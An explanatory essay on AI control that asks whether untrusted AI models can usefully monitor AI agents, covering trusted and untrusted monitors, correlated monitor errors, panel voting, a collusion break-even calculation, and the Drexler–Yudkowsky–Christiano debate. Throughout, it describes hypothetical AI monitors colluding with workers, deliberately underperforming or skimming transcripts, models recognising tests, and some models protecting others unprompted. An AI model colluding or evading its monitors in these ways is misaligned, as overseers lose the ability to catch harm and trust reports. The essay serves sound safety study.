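# Whether AI systems that cannot be fully trusted can usefully monitor one another

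## What it means for untrusted AI systems to monitor one another

In AI monitoring, one AI model reads what another does and flags whatever looks harmful. It is mainly used on agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, writing and running code, searching the web and operating other software. The agent being watched is the worker, and the model watching it is the monitor. The monitor reads a transcript of the worker's actions, outputs and, where available, written reasoning. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The monitor is often itself one of the most advanced models, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this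 as the typical case.

The models best able to understand a capable agent are other capable models, and developers cannot fully trust those either. Such a monitor might share the agent's blind spots or deliberately hide its misbehavior.

Developers accept the risk because agents produce more activity than people can read. After a 2026 hack that involved a swarm of AI agents, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person who reads 250 words a minute would need roughly fifty hours to read a million tokens. The investigators used AI models for much of the reading and spent about $400,000 on it, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. A company that runs thousands of agents around the clock faces the same problem every day. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's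 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the company's staff could not feasibly check every code change, experiment and internet query. In a talk also titled *AI Control*, Phuong (2025) expected that within a few years agents would run for days at a time with access to sensitive internal systems, in numbers too large for meaningful human oversight.

### Why a model can be untrusted with a clean record

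Alignment, the first line of defence, means training a model not to attempt harmful things. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023 for the work of keeping an AI system from causing serious harm even if alignment has failed and the system is trying to cause it. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals badly at odds with those of its developers. A developer can check this by measuring how much harm the model is able to cause, without first determining whether it is inclined to cause any.

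Control researchers divide models into trusted and untrusted. A trusted model is one that its developers judge unlikely to subvert oversight deliberately, usually because it is less capable, though it can still make mistakes. An untrusted model is capable enough that its developers cannot rule out deliberate subversion. The label "untrusted" reflects the developers' evidence, so it can apply to a model that has never misbehaved.

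*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, sets out four claims a developer would need to support: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that any reasoning about it would be discovered. Each is a claim about an absence, and the tests are becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, reports that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Taylor, lead author of the underlying study, adds that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. A good score may therefore show only that the model behaves well when tested.

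The remaining argument for trusting a model is mostly that it is not good enough at scheming to succeed. *Untrusted monitoring is default, trusted monitoring is not*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that this argument holds below some level of capability. Nobody knows whether it holds above that level, so a model can lose its trusted status simply by becoming more capable.

The same essay doubts that any company will announce it when this happens, because thorough tests of trustworthiness are expensive, staff will disagree about the results, and admitting that a new model can't be trusted is bad publicity. The essay also treats trust as specific to a task, so a developer that has tested a model hard on monitoring may trust it for that job and no other. This is a sensible way to think about most tools, and it makes untrusted monitoring seem less reckless. But it depends on the tests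 resembling real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both, which is in doubt if the model can recognize tests.

### The choice between understanding and trust

A developer has to choose between a trusted monitor that may not understand what a stronger AI worker is doing and a more capable monitor that may not be trustworthy. Using the more capable model is called untrusted monitoring.

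Oversight can often fail when the overseer is much weaker than the system it monitors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimates how often it succeeds when the stronger side leads by 400 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A chess player with that lead expects to score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. Across four games, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, and less often against even stronger systems. The wide range means that the weaker overseer's disadvantage depends heavily on the task.

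Extra computing time can also partly make up for a monitor's weakness. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, it helped a weak monitor do better on a strong agent, and it helped more when the monitor could read the agent's written reasoning as well. Trusted monitors should therefore be judged on how well they do with ample computing time and a full transcript. A weaker model is not always cheaper, either. *Untrusted monitoring is default* points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was cheaper and faster to run than the older Opus 4, which removes one of the usual reasons for preferring an old model as monitor.

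### Who monitors whom

The simplest untrusted monitor is a fresh copy of the worker model, instructed to review the worker's actions. *Untrusted monitoring*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes this as the usual arrangement. A copy can keep up with the worker however capable the worker becomes, but it also has the same dispositions, so if one instance is scheming, the other is too. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a process in which the monitor flags suspicious transcripts after the worker has acted. Human reviewers then read those transcripts, judge whether the behaviour is concerning and decide how to respond. A monitor can instead block an action before it takes effect, in which case a reviewer decides whether to allow it. Either way, people don't see the transcripts that the monitor passes unless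 the company also reads some at random.

The monitor can be another model from the same family, meaning a group of models from one developer that share architecture, data or training lineage. An older or smaller model in the family is the natural candidate for a trusted monitor, since staff have known it longer and it is less able to scheme. One as strong as the worker is as untrusted as a copy of the worker would be, though its training will have differed somewhat. Human reviewers have the same role as before, but the choice of monitor affects which cases reach them. A monitor that cannot follow the worker's code will send them more harmless cases or let more harmful ones through.

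A model from another developer shares less history with the model it monitors, so it may make different mistakes. But a company that uses one to monitor internal work must show confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. Outside auditors can more freely combine models from different developers. Hall and Thompson ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled, and used those labels to judge the monitors. In everyday use, human reviewers would also read what the outside model flags.

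In a panel, several monitors review the same transcript, and a rule combines their verdicts. Calling in a person after a single objection misses less than requiring a majority, but gives people more to read. Disagreement between monitors can also trigger human review. How much the extra monitors add depends on whether they fail together, and Taylor lists finding out which monitoring methods are likely to share failures among the most useful open projects. Monitors can also work in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

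In the last arrangement, several agents share a project and check each other's work as they go, with no standing monitor. CSET compares AI control in general to employees signing off on one another's sensitive actions, and the comparison fits here. The checking agent will often read the worker's own account of a change before it reads the change. A person gets involved only when an agent escalates a problem or when the work is finished, and so may never learn what the agents settled among themselves.

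### Honest error and collusion

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to simplify the program that handles customer refunds. The agent makes several hundred edits, one of which deletes a line that requires a manager's approval for large refunds. A second model reviews and approves the edits, and the new version goes live.

The reviewing model may have made an honest error, either by missing the deletion or by failing to see what it would do. Or it may have recognised the consequence and approved the change anyway. That would be collusion, in which a monitor knowingly lets a worker's misbehaviour pass, whether or not the two have communicated. The company's log contains the same single approval in either case.

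A stronger reviewer, more computing time or a fuller view of the program would all reduce the chance of missing a flaw by accident. None of them addresses collusion, and a stronger reviewer might be better at concealing it.

Evidence that a reviewer can spot faults does not settle whether it would cover for another AI system. Suppose the company plants a hundred faulty changes and the reviewer flags 97. (OpenAI and Anthropic both check their monitors with constructed cases of this kind, according to GovAI.) This shows that the reviewer can spot such faults, but much less about what it would do with a fault that another copy of itself introduced on purpose, particularly if it can tell planted cases from real ones. Even the three misses are ambiguous, since a monitor deliberately underperforming would produce them too. Conversely, if the company could prove that the reviewer would never cover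 for a worker, it would still need to test whether the reviewer notices one missing line among several hundred edits.

Practitioners have begun to distinguish a monitor's honest errors from deliberate deception. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators check a developer's monitoring claim by claim, with separate entries for whether monitors would detect a rogue agent and whether the monitors are trusted. METR made the same distinction in its account of the 2026 hack. Its investigators warned that their AI analysts might have made errors nobody had caught, and separately that their methods were not robust to deception by those analysts. They also noticed that one of the analysts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Such a bias can have the same effect as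 a cover-up, but it requires no intent, so it counts as honest error and a developer can look for it with ordinary accuracy tests.

If developers are right to trust a monitor, it fails only through honest mistakes. An untrusted monitor will usually make fewer such mistakes when reviewing a capable worker's transcripts, but it could collude with the worker. Researchers disagree about how likely collusion is.

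### What "helps" has to mean

An untrusted monitor is useful only if it helps people catch more harm for the same effort than they would with a trusted monitor alone, since the developer could have used the trusted one instead. Comparing it with having no monitor is too easy a test, because almost any monitor would pass by flagging a few harmful transcripts.

Human effort has to be held fixed because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, but humans still have to review every case. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They compared their auditors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which on ten million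 harmless runs would send 500,000 transcripts to human reviewers. By contrast, OpenAI's internal system produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs over five months, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026.

Suppose a company's staff can read 200 transcripts a week, and 20 of the agents' runs in one week were harmful. When the trusted monitor picks the 200, the staff find 8 of the harmful runs. When the untrusted monitor picks them, alone or together with the trusted one, the staff find 14. If the staff had needed to read 600 transcripts to find 14, the comparison would not show that the untrusted monitor was better, since the trusted monitor might also have reached 14 with 600. The monitors also need equal computing budgets, because extra time can help a weak monitor a lot.

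The figure of 14 also applies to deliberate sabotage by a copy of the monitor only if the company measured it on such sabotage. If it used ordinary mistakes instead, the true number for sabotage could be anything down to zero. A company that had retired its trusted monitor because of the 14, or let its staff read less, could then catch fewer than the original 8.

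## What probability theory says a second monitor adds

A company that doubts its trusted monitor can run an untrusted one beside it and have people review whatever either one flags. The gain depends on how many harmful transcripts the untrusted monitor catches that the trusted one misses. Testing each monitor separately doesn't measure this, because two monitors that each miss few cases may miss the same ones.

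### How often two monitors miss the same case

Call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. If the monitors err independently, the share of harmful cases that both miss is the product p₁p₂. In general it is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the error correlation, a measure of how far two models err on the same cases beyond what chance would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of AI models that judge the same claims. They count a false agreement whenever both models accept a false claim, so that neither raises an objection. Two monitors that both pass a harmful transcript fail in the same way.

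The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a monitor scores 1 on each harmful case it misses and 0 on each one it catches, its average score is its miss rate p, and the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)). The product of the two monitors' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

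The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is extra overlap, which arises when the same cases are hard for both monitors. It is zero when ρ is 0 and negative when each monitor tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose monitor A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful transcripts (10%) and monitor B misses 50 (5%). If their errors are independent, both miss the same 5 transcripts (0.5%). If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 0.025, so both miss about 25, five times as many. Gorbett and colleagues measured a slightly lower average correlation, 0.25, between the text verdicts of paired models.

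B misses only 50 transcripts, so at most 50 can get past both monitors. If all 50 do, adding A to B catches nothing more, yet the correlation is only 0.69, because it can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. A company that measured 0.69 and assumed the maximum was 1 would wrongly conclude that A still caught some of B's misses. The lowest possible joint miss rate is zero, or p₁ + p₂ − 1 if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%.

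Monitor A's contribution is the share of monitor B's misses that it catches. In the example, A catches 90% of them if the monitors' errors are independent, about half at ρ = 0.3, and none at the highest possible correlation. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same problem in medicine. When two tests are positively dependent, the second detects a smaller share of infections among people the first has cleared than it does overall. A company that tested A by itself would find that it catches 90% of harmful transcripts, but would not learn what share of B's misses it catches.

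Correlation between monitors' misses increases joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are good. If both monitors have miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second misses a case the first has missed with probability p + ρ(1 − p). Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of harmful cases would both miss 1 in 10,000. At ρ = 0.3, they would both miss about 31 in 10,000. For two monitors that each miss 40%, the same correlation raises joint misses only from 16% to 23%. Gorbett and colleagues attribute about half of the false agreement in their experiments to correlation, but error rates there averaged roughly 20%, and for monitors that rarely miss, correlation would account for most of the joint misses.

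However, a less correlated partner is not always a better one. Suppose the company replaces A with monitor C, from another developer. C's correlation with B is 0.15, half of A's, but C misses 25% of harmful transcripts. B and C jointly miss about 2.7%, slightly more than the 2.5% for B and A, because C's higher miss rate outweighs the benefit of its lower correlation.

The company also has to measure ρ on harmful cases alone. Most agent transcripts are harmless, so a single figure for all of them would mainly reflect whether two monitors raise the same false alarms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses separate correlations for patients with and without a disease. In its example, a repeated stool test for bowel cancer, the correlation was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest.

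### Panels and the assumption of independence

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, chosen to avoid ties, decide between two possible answers, that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they err independently. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

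Monitors can violate the independence assumption without communicating. Voters who have no influence on one another still err together if something influences them all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods among the common causes. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors normally share evidence in this way. So do several monitors reading one transcript. If the transcript leaves out the step that made an action harmful, a hundred monitors may miss the harm as easily as one. In versions of the theorem that allow for misleading evidence, larger groups are still more reliable, but the majority's reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way.

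A formula from survey statistics shows how much a panel loses to correlation. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel therefore carries the information of about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The idea that several dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones is at least as old as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

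*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. When the judges picked the better of two answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine votes counted as 9/4.52, or about two, independent votes. At that correlation, three votes count as 1.6, five count as 1.8, and a panel of any size counts as no more than 1/ρ, or 2.3. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes an AI system for labelling products in online shops, applies the same arithmetic to 21 combinations of models and prompts. Their average correlation was 0.36, so they counted as about 2.6 votes.

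A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges together outperformed every one of them alone, although the best of Kohli's nine did better alone than the panel did. But a low effective number makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. On another of Kohli's tasks, deciding how one sentence bears on another, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot distinguish a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. Likewise, staff who see only that nine monitors have passed a transcript cannot tell whether it was harmless or whether all nine overlooked the same thing.

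A drawback of independence is that monitors disagree more often. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. A company that sent every such split to a person would need people to review most of its transcripts. To avoid that, it would have to ignore small minorities, even when they were right.

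### Majority votes and single flags

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a quiz, the models can't be combined to score 98.4%, because nobody knows in advance which one to believe. A monitoring system can get closer to that figure by having a person check whenever any one monitor raises a flag, but this requires more checking than a majority vote.

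Under that rule, a harmful transcript escapes only if every monitor passes it. For two monitors, the joint-miss formula gives the escape rate exactly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more, neither the pairwise correlations nor the effective number of votes determines it. Suppose that three monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful transcripts and that every pair has 30 misses in common. If all three miss the same 30, those 30 escape. If each pair shares a separate 30, no transcript gets past all three monitors, so none escape. In both cases, each pair has a correlation of 0.22 and the effective number of votes is 2.1. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work showing a similar problem with majority voting, where identical pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracy.

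A company should therefore run the whole panel on the same harmful cases and count the cases that every member misses. Estimating that number from how often pairs of members fail together will probably underestimate it for a large panel. When Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 AI models, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations.

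Chen explains the discrepancy with a simple model. With probability π, all members fail on a case together; otherwise, each fails independently with probability α. The chance that all n members fail is then π + (1 − π)αⁿ. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below π. In monitoring, π could be the share of harmful acts that leave no recognisable sign in the transcript. If all the monitors are copies of one untrusted model, π must also include the probability that they all collude.

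### How much collusion a better monitor can afford

An untrusted monitor can be better than a trusted one at detecting harmful acts and still catch fewer on average, because it might collude. Suppose the untrusted monitor catches a share d of harmful acts when it is honest, but colludes with probability c and then catches none. On average it catches (1 − c)d. The trusted monitor never colludes and catches a smaller share, t. The untrusted monitor catches more on average only if (1 − c)d is greater than t, so c must be below 1 − t/d.

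With d = 0.9 and t = 0.6, the break-even point is one third. Replacing this trusted monitor with the untrusted one would benefit a company if the probability of collusion were 20% and harm it if the probability were 40%. The break-even point depends heavily on how much weaker the trusted monitor is. It would be only 11% if the trusted monitor caught 80% of harmful acts, and two thirds if it caught 30%. Giving a trusted monitor more computing time so that it catches more harmful acts therefore also lowers the risk of collusion that a company has reason to accept.

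The company could instead keep both monitors and let either raise a flag. If the monitors miss cases independently, apart from collusion, the pair catches t + (1 − t)(1 − c)d, which is everything the trusted monitor catches plus what the untrusted monitor catches of the rest.

| Probability of collusion (c) | Untrusted monitor alone | Trusted monitor alone | Either can raise a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
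| 0 | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 60% | 78% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Adding the untrusted monitor never lowers detection in this model, even when collusion is certain, because it cannot remove the first monitor's flags. This holds even if the monitors' errors are correlated, though correlation reduces the gain. If the honest monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.3, the pair would catch about 92% rather than 96% when c = 0, and about 76% rather than 78% when c = 0.5.

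Two copies of the untrusted model would do far worse than this mixed pair. Suppose c = 0.5 and the copies either both collude or both act honestly. One copy would catch 45% of harmful acts. Adding a second copy would raise this to only about 50%, even if the copies' misses when honest were independent, which is a generous assumption. Adding the weaker trusted monitor instead would raise it to 78%, because the trusted monitor keeps working when the untrusted model colludes.

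An average can also hide how the failures are distributed. A collusion probability of 0.5 might mean that the monitor covers for the worker in half of all harmful cases, and the mixed pair would then catch about 78% over a year. Or it might mean that the company doesn't know whether the model colludes at all, and the pair would then catch either 96% or 60%. If the same model watched every agent in the company and did collude, all of the company's monitoring would weaken at once. That is worse than the average suggests, particularly if a single undetected act could do irreversible damage.

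The value of c may also vary with the stakes. A model might reliably report petty rule-breaking but cover for a serious attempt to escape human control. The value measured on minor cases would then be well below the break-even point, even though the value in serious cases was above it.

### What this calculation leaves out

The calculation counts a harmful act as caught once a monitor flags it, but a person still has to read the flagged transcript and recognise the problem. A second monitor can make that harder.

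If either monitor can raise a flag, people receive the false alarms of both, with shared ones counted once. Fanshawe and colleagues consider two medical tests that each detect about 90% of disease and wrongly flag about 10% of healthy people. If the tests' errors are independent, acting on either positive result raises detection to 99% but nearly doubles false alarms, to 19%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, detection reaches only 94.5% and false alarms rise to about 14%. The ideal pair of monitors would therefore miss different harmful transcripts but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

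The stool-test data in the same review show how a company could get more false alarms from a second monitor without detecting any more real problems. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. Repeating it missed the tenth again and wrongly flagged another 48 of 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to show that repeating the test never helps.

The number of extra flags also depends on how rare harmful transcripts are. Extra flags matter more when reviewers have no spare time to read them, and adding a monitor can then lower detection. Suppose that the trusted monitor's flags already fill the reviewers' week, and that the untrusted monitor flags the same number of transcripts, nearly all of them different. If both monitors are honest, together they flag 96% of harmful acts, but reviewers who read a random half of the combined flags find only 48%. If the untrusted monitor colludes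 and all its flags are false alarms, they find 30%. They would have found 60% by reading only the trusted monitor's flags.

The company could read the trusted monitor's flags first, which would preserve the 60% but leave no time for the second monitor's flags. Or it could raise both monitors' thresholds for flagging until it had time to read all their flags each week. Each monitor would then catch less than the calculation assumes, and the company would have to test whether the pair still caught more than the trusted monitor would alone, with the whole week's reading time spent on its flags.

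People may also become less careful when a second monitor raises no flag, a risk familiar from other systems with backups. Suppose the untrusted monitor always colludes, and reviewers dismiss a quarter of the trusted monitor's correct flags because the untrusted monitor, the stronger model, did not flag the same acts. Reviewers would then act on 45% of harmful acts instead of 60%.

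## Arguments over whether AI monitors would collude or inform

The break-even calculation takes the probability of collusion as given. Some researchers think developers can make collusion very unlikely by choosing the right mix of systems, while others think sufficiently capable AIs would collude under almost any arrangement. The two groups are mostly considering different systems, so it matters how capable the monitor is and whether it is a copy of the worker.

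### What makes collusion fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes the optimistic case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), restating an earlier argument. Drexler assumes that the AI systems are highly capable and entirely self-interested, and asks what would still make collusion a losing strategy for them.

Collusion is easy for a small group of similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is easier still if the plan can survive one system's refusal to join, and if all the systems know that these conditions hold. Drexler proposes reversing every condition. A developer would use many systems with different training histories and opposed aims, and let information pass between them only through a few channels. Each system would make a single decision, without seeing the others' decisions or knowing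 much about the wider situation, and one honest report would be enough to expose a plan to collude.

As with honest errors, extra monitors help only if they don't fail together. If ten monitors each have an 80% chance of going along with a cover-up, all ten do so about 11% of the time when they decide independently, but 80% of the time when they always make the same decision.

Drexler points out that competing proposals and independent critics also make answers more reliable, which gives developers another reason to build systems this way. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he calls collusion "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement".

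Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion fit less well when AIs monitor agents. His argument concerns systems that answer questions, but a coding agent may work for hours or days under the same monitor. The monitor also has to read what the worker writes, so the company cannot stop the worker from communicating with the monitor without ending the monitoring. And Drexler argues against the claim that capable AIs would inevitably collude, which a single workable design would refute. A company needs to know that its own design works, and in the usual design the only monitor is a fresh copy of the worker, which makes the two as similar as possible.

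### What coordination would take

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than people), each with different goals, would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. He argues that people could not join their agreements because people cannot reason reliably about the systems' code.

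In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. It can make this offer without knowing what the checker wants. Normally the checker might as well report the design, because it would foresee that the designer would have no reason to share once the design had passed. But if the checker can examine the designer and verify that it will share, both gain from the deal.

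This argument assumes very capable AI systems. Yudkowsky notes that the need to verify the commitment "excludes human-level intelligences", and a second version of the example, which needs no such commitment, still requires a superhuman checker. The checker would have to predict reliably how another system would act, including in a situation that has not yet arisen, and surpassing people at mathematics or programming would not be enough by itself to make that possible.

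Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that reasoning about code is unlikely to matter much when AIs first begin to cooperate. Early systems will probably be so messy that they can understand one another only by watching behaviour, as people would. Christiano agrees that, in the longer term, people would have little chance of controlling a server farm full of incredibly powerful unaligned AIs.

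Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky concentrates too much on the AIs' incentives. Developers could use gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher scores, to train a monitor that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, even if it would gain by staying silent. Oversight would therefore fail only if the AIs favoured cooperating with one another and this kind of training also failed.

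That is a good reason to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a trained monitor is safe. Developers can penalise a monitor for silence only when they find out what it should have reported. Christiano accepts that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motivations would all behave well in training to preserve their influence. A monitor with an excellent training record might therefore report misbehaviour either because it is disposed to or only because it expects someone to check.

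### Copies and models from different developers

Yudkowsky's example concerns two systems with different goals. A monitor that is a copy of the worker could collude with far less ability, because it could ask what it would do in the worker's place instead of analysing the worker's code. If both copies wanted the same thing, they might not need a deal.

Whether two copies of a model share interests depends on the kind of goal the model has. If its goal is a particular change in the world, such as its developer losing control of it, one copy's success also serves the other. If each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, a monitor that scores points for catching misconduct gains by reporting the worker, so copies with identical training can still have opposed interests. The copies also have different instructions, and one told to look for faults may behave differently than it would as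 the worker.

Models from different developers come closer to meeting Drexler's conditions, although they learn from much of the same public text. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong essay, argues that their differences would matter less as they became more capable. Some methods of reasoning are better than others, so separately built superintelligences would all arrive at the better ones. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and they could make deals without communicating. However, systems that reason alike may still want different things, and they would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

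| What collusion requires | Copies of one model | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to cooperate | The same goal, if it concerns the world and not each copy's own score | A common interest or a bargain |
| Predicting the other's choice | Asking what it would do itself | Knowing the other's behaviour well, or being able to analyse its code |
| Confidence that the other will keep its side | Hardly needed if both want the same outcome | A commitment it can verify, or repeated dealings |
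| No other monitor reporting | Extra copies will probably decide alike | Each extra model may decide differently |

Drexler's argument therefore offers little reassurance about a monitor that is a copy of the worker. Yudkowsky's gives little reason to expect models from different developers to strike bargains until they can predict one another much better. But models may not need bargains to collude. In experiments, some models have protected others without being told to, and in a 2026 case agents cooperated without permission. Control research generally finds that untrusted monitoring can add protection if developers also take precautions against collusion.

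### The price of an honest supervisor

For decades, economists have studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1986, analyses a three-level hierarchy in which a principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report on it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is a factory worker who makes pieces and the supervisor is an engineer.

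The worker decides how much care to take. The owner sees that the pieces have arrived but not how careful the worker was. The engineer inspects a sample, estimates how many pieces are faulty and reports to the owner, who wants to pay the worker less when there are more faults.

If the owner can see every payment, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the report. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, even a small bribe buys a clean report, because an engineer on a fixed wage gains nothing by being honest. Tirole shows that if the owner observes only delivery, and the engineer can always understate the faults, the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

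In the 1986 version, the engineer can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the owner can outbid the worker with a large enough reward for reporting. Suppose the worker will lose a $1,000 bonus if the engineer shows the owner the faulty pieces. If the owner offers the engineer $600 for the evidence, the worker can offer $700 for silence, which leaves the engineer $100 better off and the worker with $300 of the bonus. If the owner offers $1,200, the worker would have to pay more than the bonus is worth to match it.

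Bribes are often favours rather than money, as Tirole notes, and a favour may be worth less to the engineer than it costs the worker. The engineer may also doubt that the owner will pay. Let R be the reward and q the probability, in the engineer's view, of receiving it. Let B be what the worker would lose if reported, and k the share of a bribe's cost that reaches the engineer as a benefit. An engineer who cares only about expected gain reports if

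qR > kB

If B is $1,000 and favours keep 70% of their value, a reward of just over $700 is enough when the engineer is sure of receiving it. If the engineer thinks the owner will pay only half the time, the reward must exceed $1,400.

Harsher punishment increases the bribe a worker could offer for silence. A worker who stood to lose a job worth $20,000 instead of a $1,000 bonus could offer twenty times as much. Tirole concludes that the possibility of such coalitions greatly restricts the rewards and penalties an organisation can use. Long relationships add to the problem because people have time to return favours. Tirole suggests this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts.

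As evidence that such coalitions occur, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Managers there found it very hard to get information from foremen, who usually sided with the employees. This fits the model, but the foremen might also have done so out of loyalty or to avoid trouble on the shop floor.

A principal can deter collusion more easily if it can observe results. The owner can cut the engineer's pay when customers return faulty pieces, so the engineer loses money by hiding faults. Similarly, an AI developer that discovers a harmful act can check whether the monitor passed it, though some harm may never be discovered, or may be discovered too late.

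A supervisor can also collude by not monitoring. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this risk under some conditions, which depend on how readily and cheaply monitoring produces information. An AI monitor could collude in this way by deliberately skimming a long transcript, which would leave it with no evidence to hide.

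### Rewards for confessing

Competition authorities try to break up cartels by offering leniency to members who confess. The first firm to come forward with evidence can usually escape punishment altogether. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of MAN, a manufacturer that revealed a European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other members a combined €2.93 billion in 2016.

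Leniency works partly by making cartel members distrust one another. Suppose a firm will earn $50 million if its cartel stays secret and pay a $100 million fine if it is exposed. The authorities have a 20% chance of discovering it unaided. Keeping quiet is worth $20 million on average, so the firm prefers it to confessing, which would bring immunity but no profit. Now suppose the firm thinks there is a 25% chance that its partner will confess. The risk of exposure rises to 40%, and keeping quiet costs $10 million on average, so the firm does better to confess first. Without immunity it would still keep quiet, since confessing would cost $100 million.

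It is hard to measure how well leniency works, because researchers can study only the cartels that come to light. If discoveries fall after a new policy, there may be fewer cartels or the authorities may be missing more of them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used a model of cartel behaviour to separate these effects and applied it to every US indictment and information report from a 20-year period. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Other studies' results are more mixed, and many firms apply for leniency only after an investigation has begun. The example suggests that they wait because a firm has little reason to confess until it thinks exposure is likely. Leniency therefore works best when authorities can also find cartels on their own.

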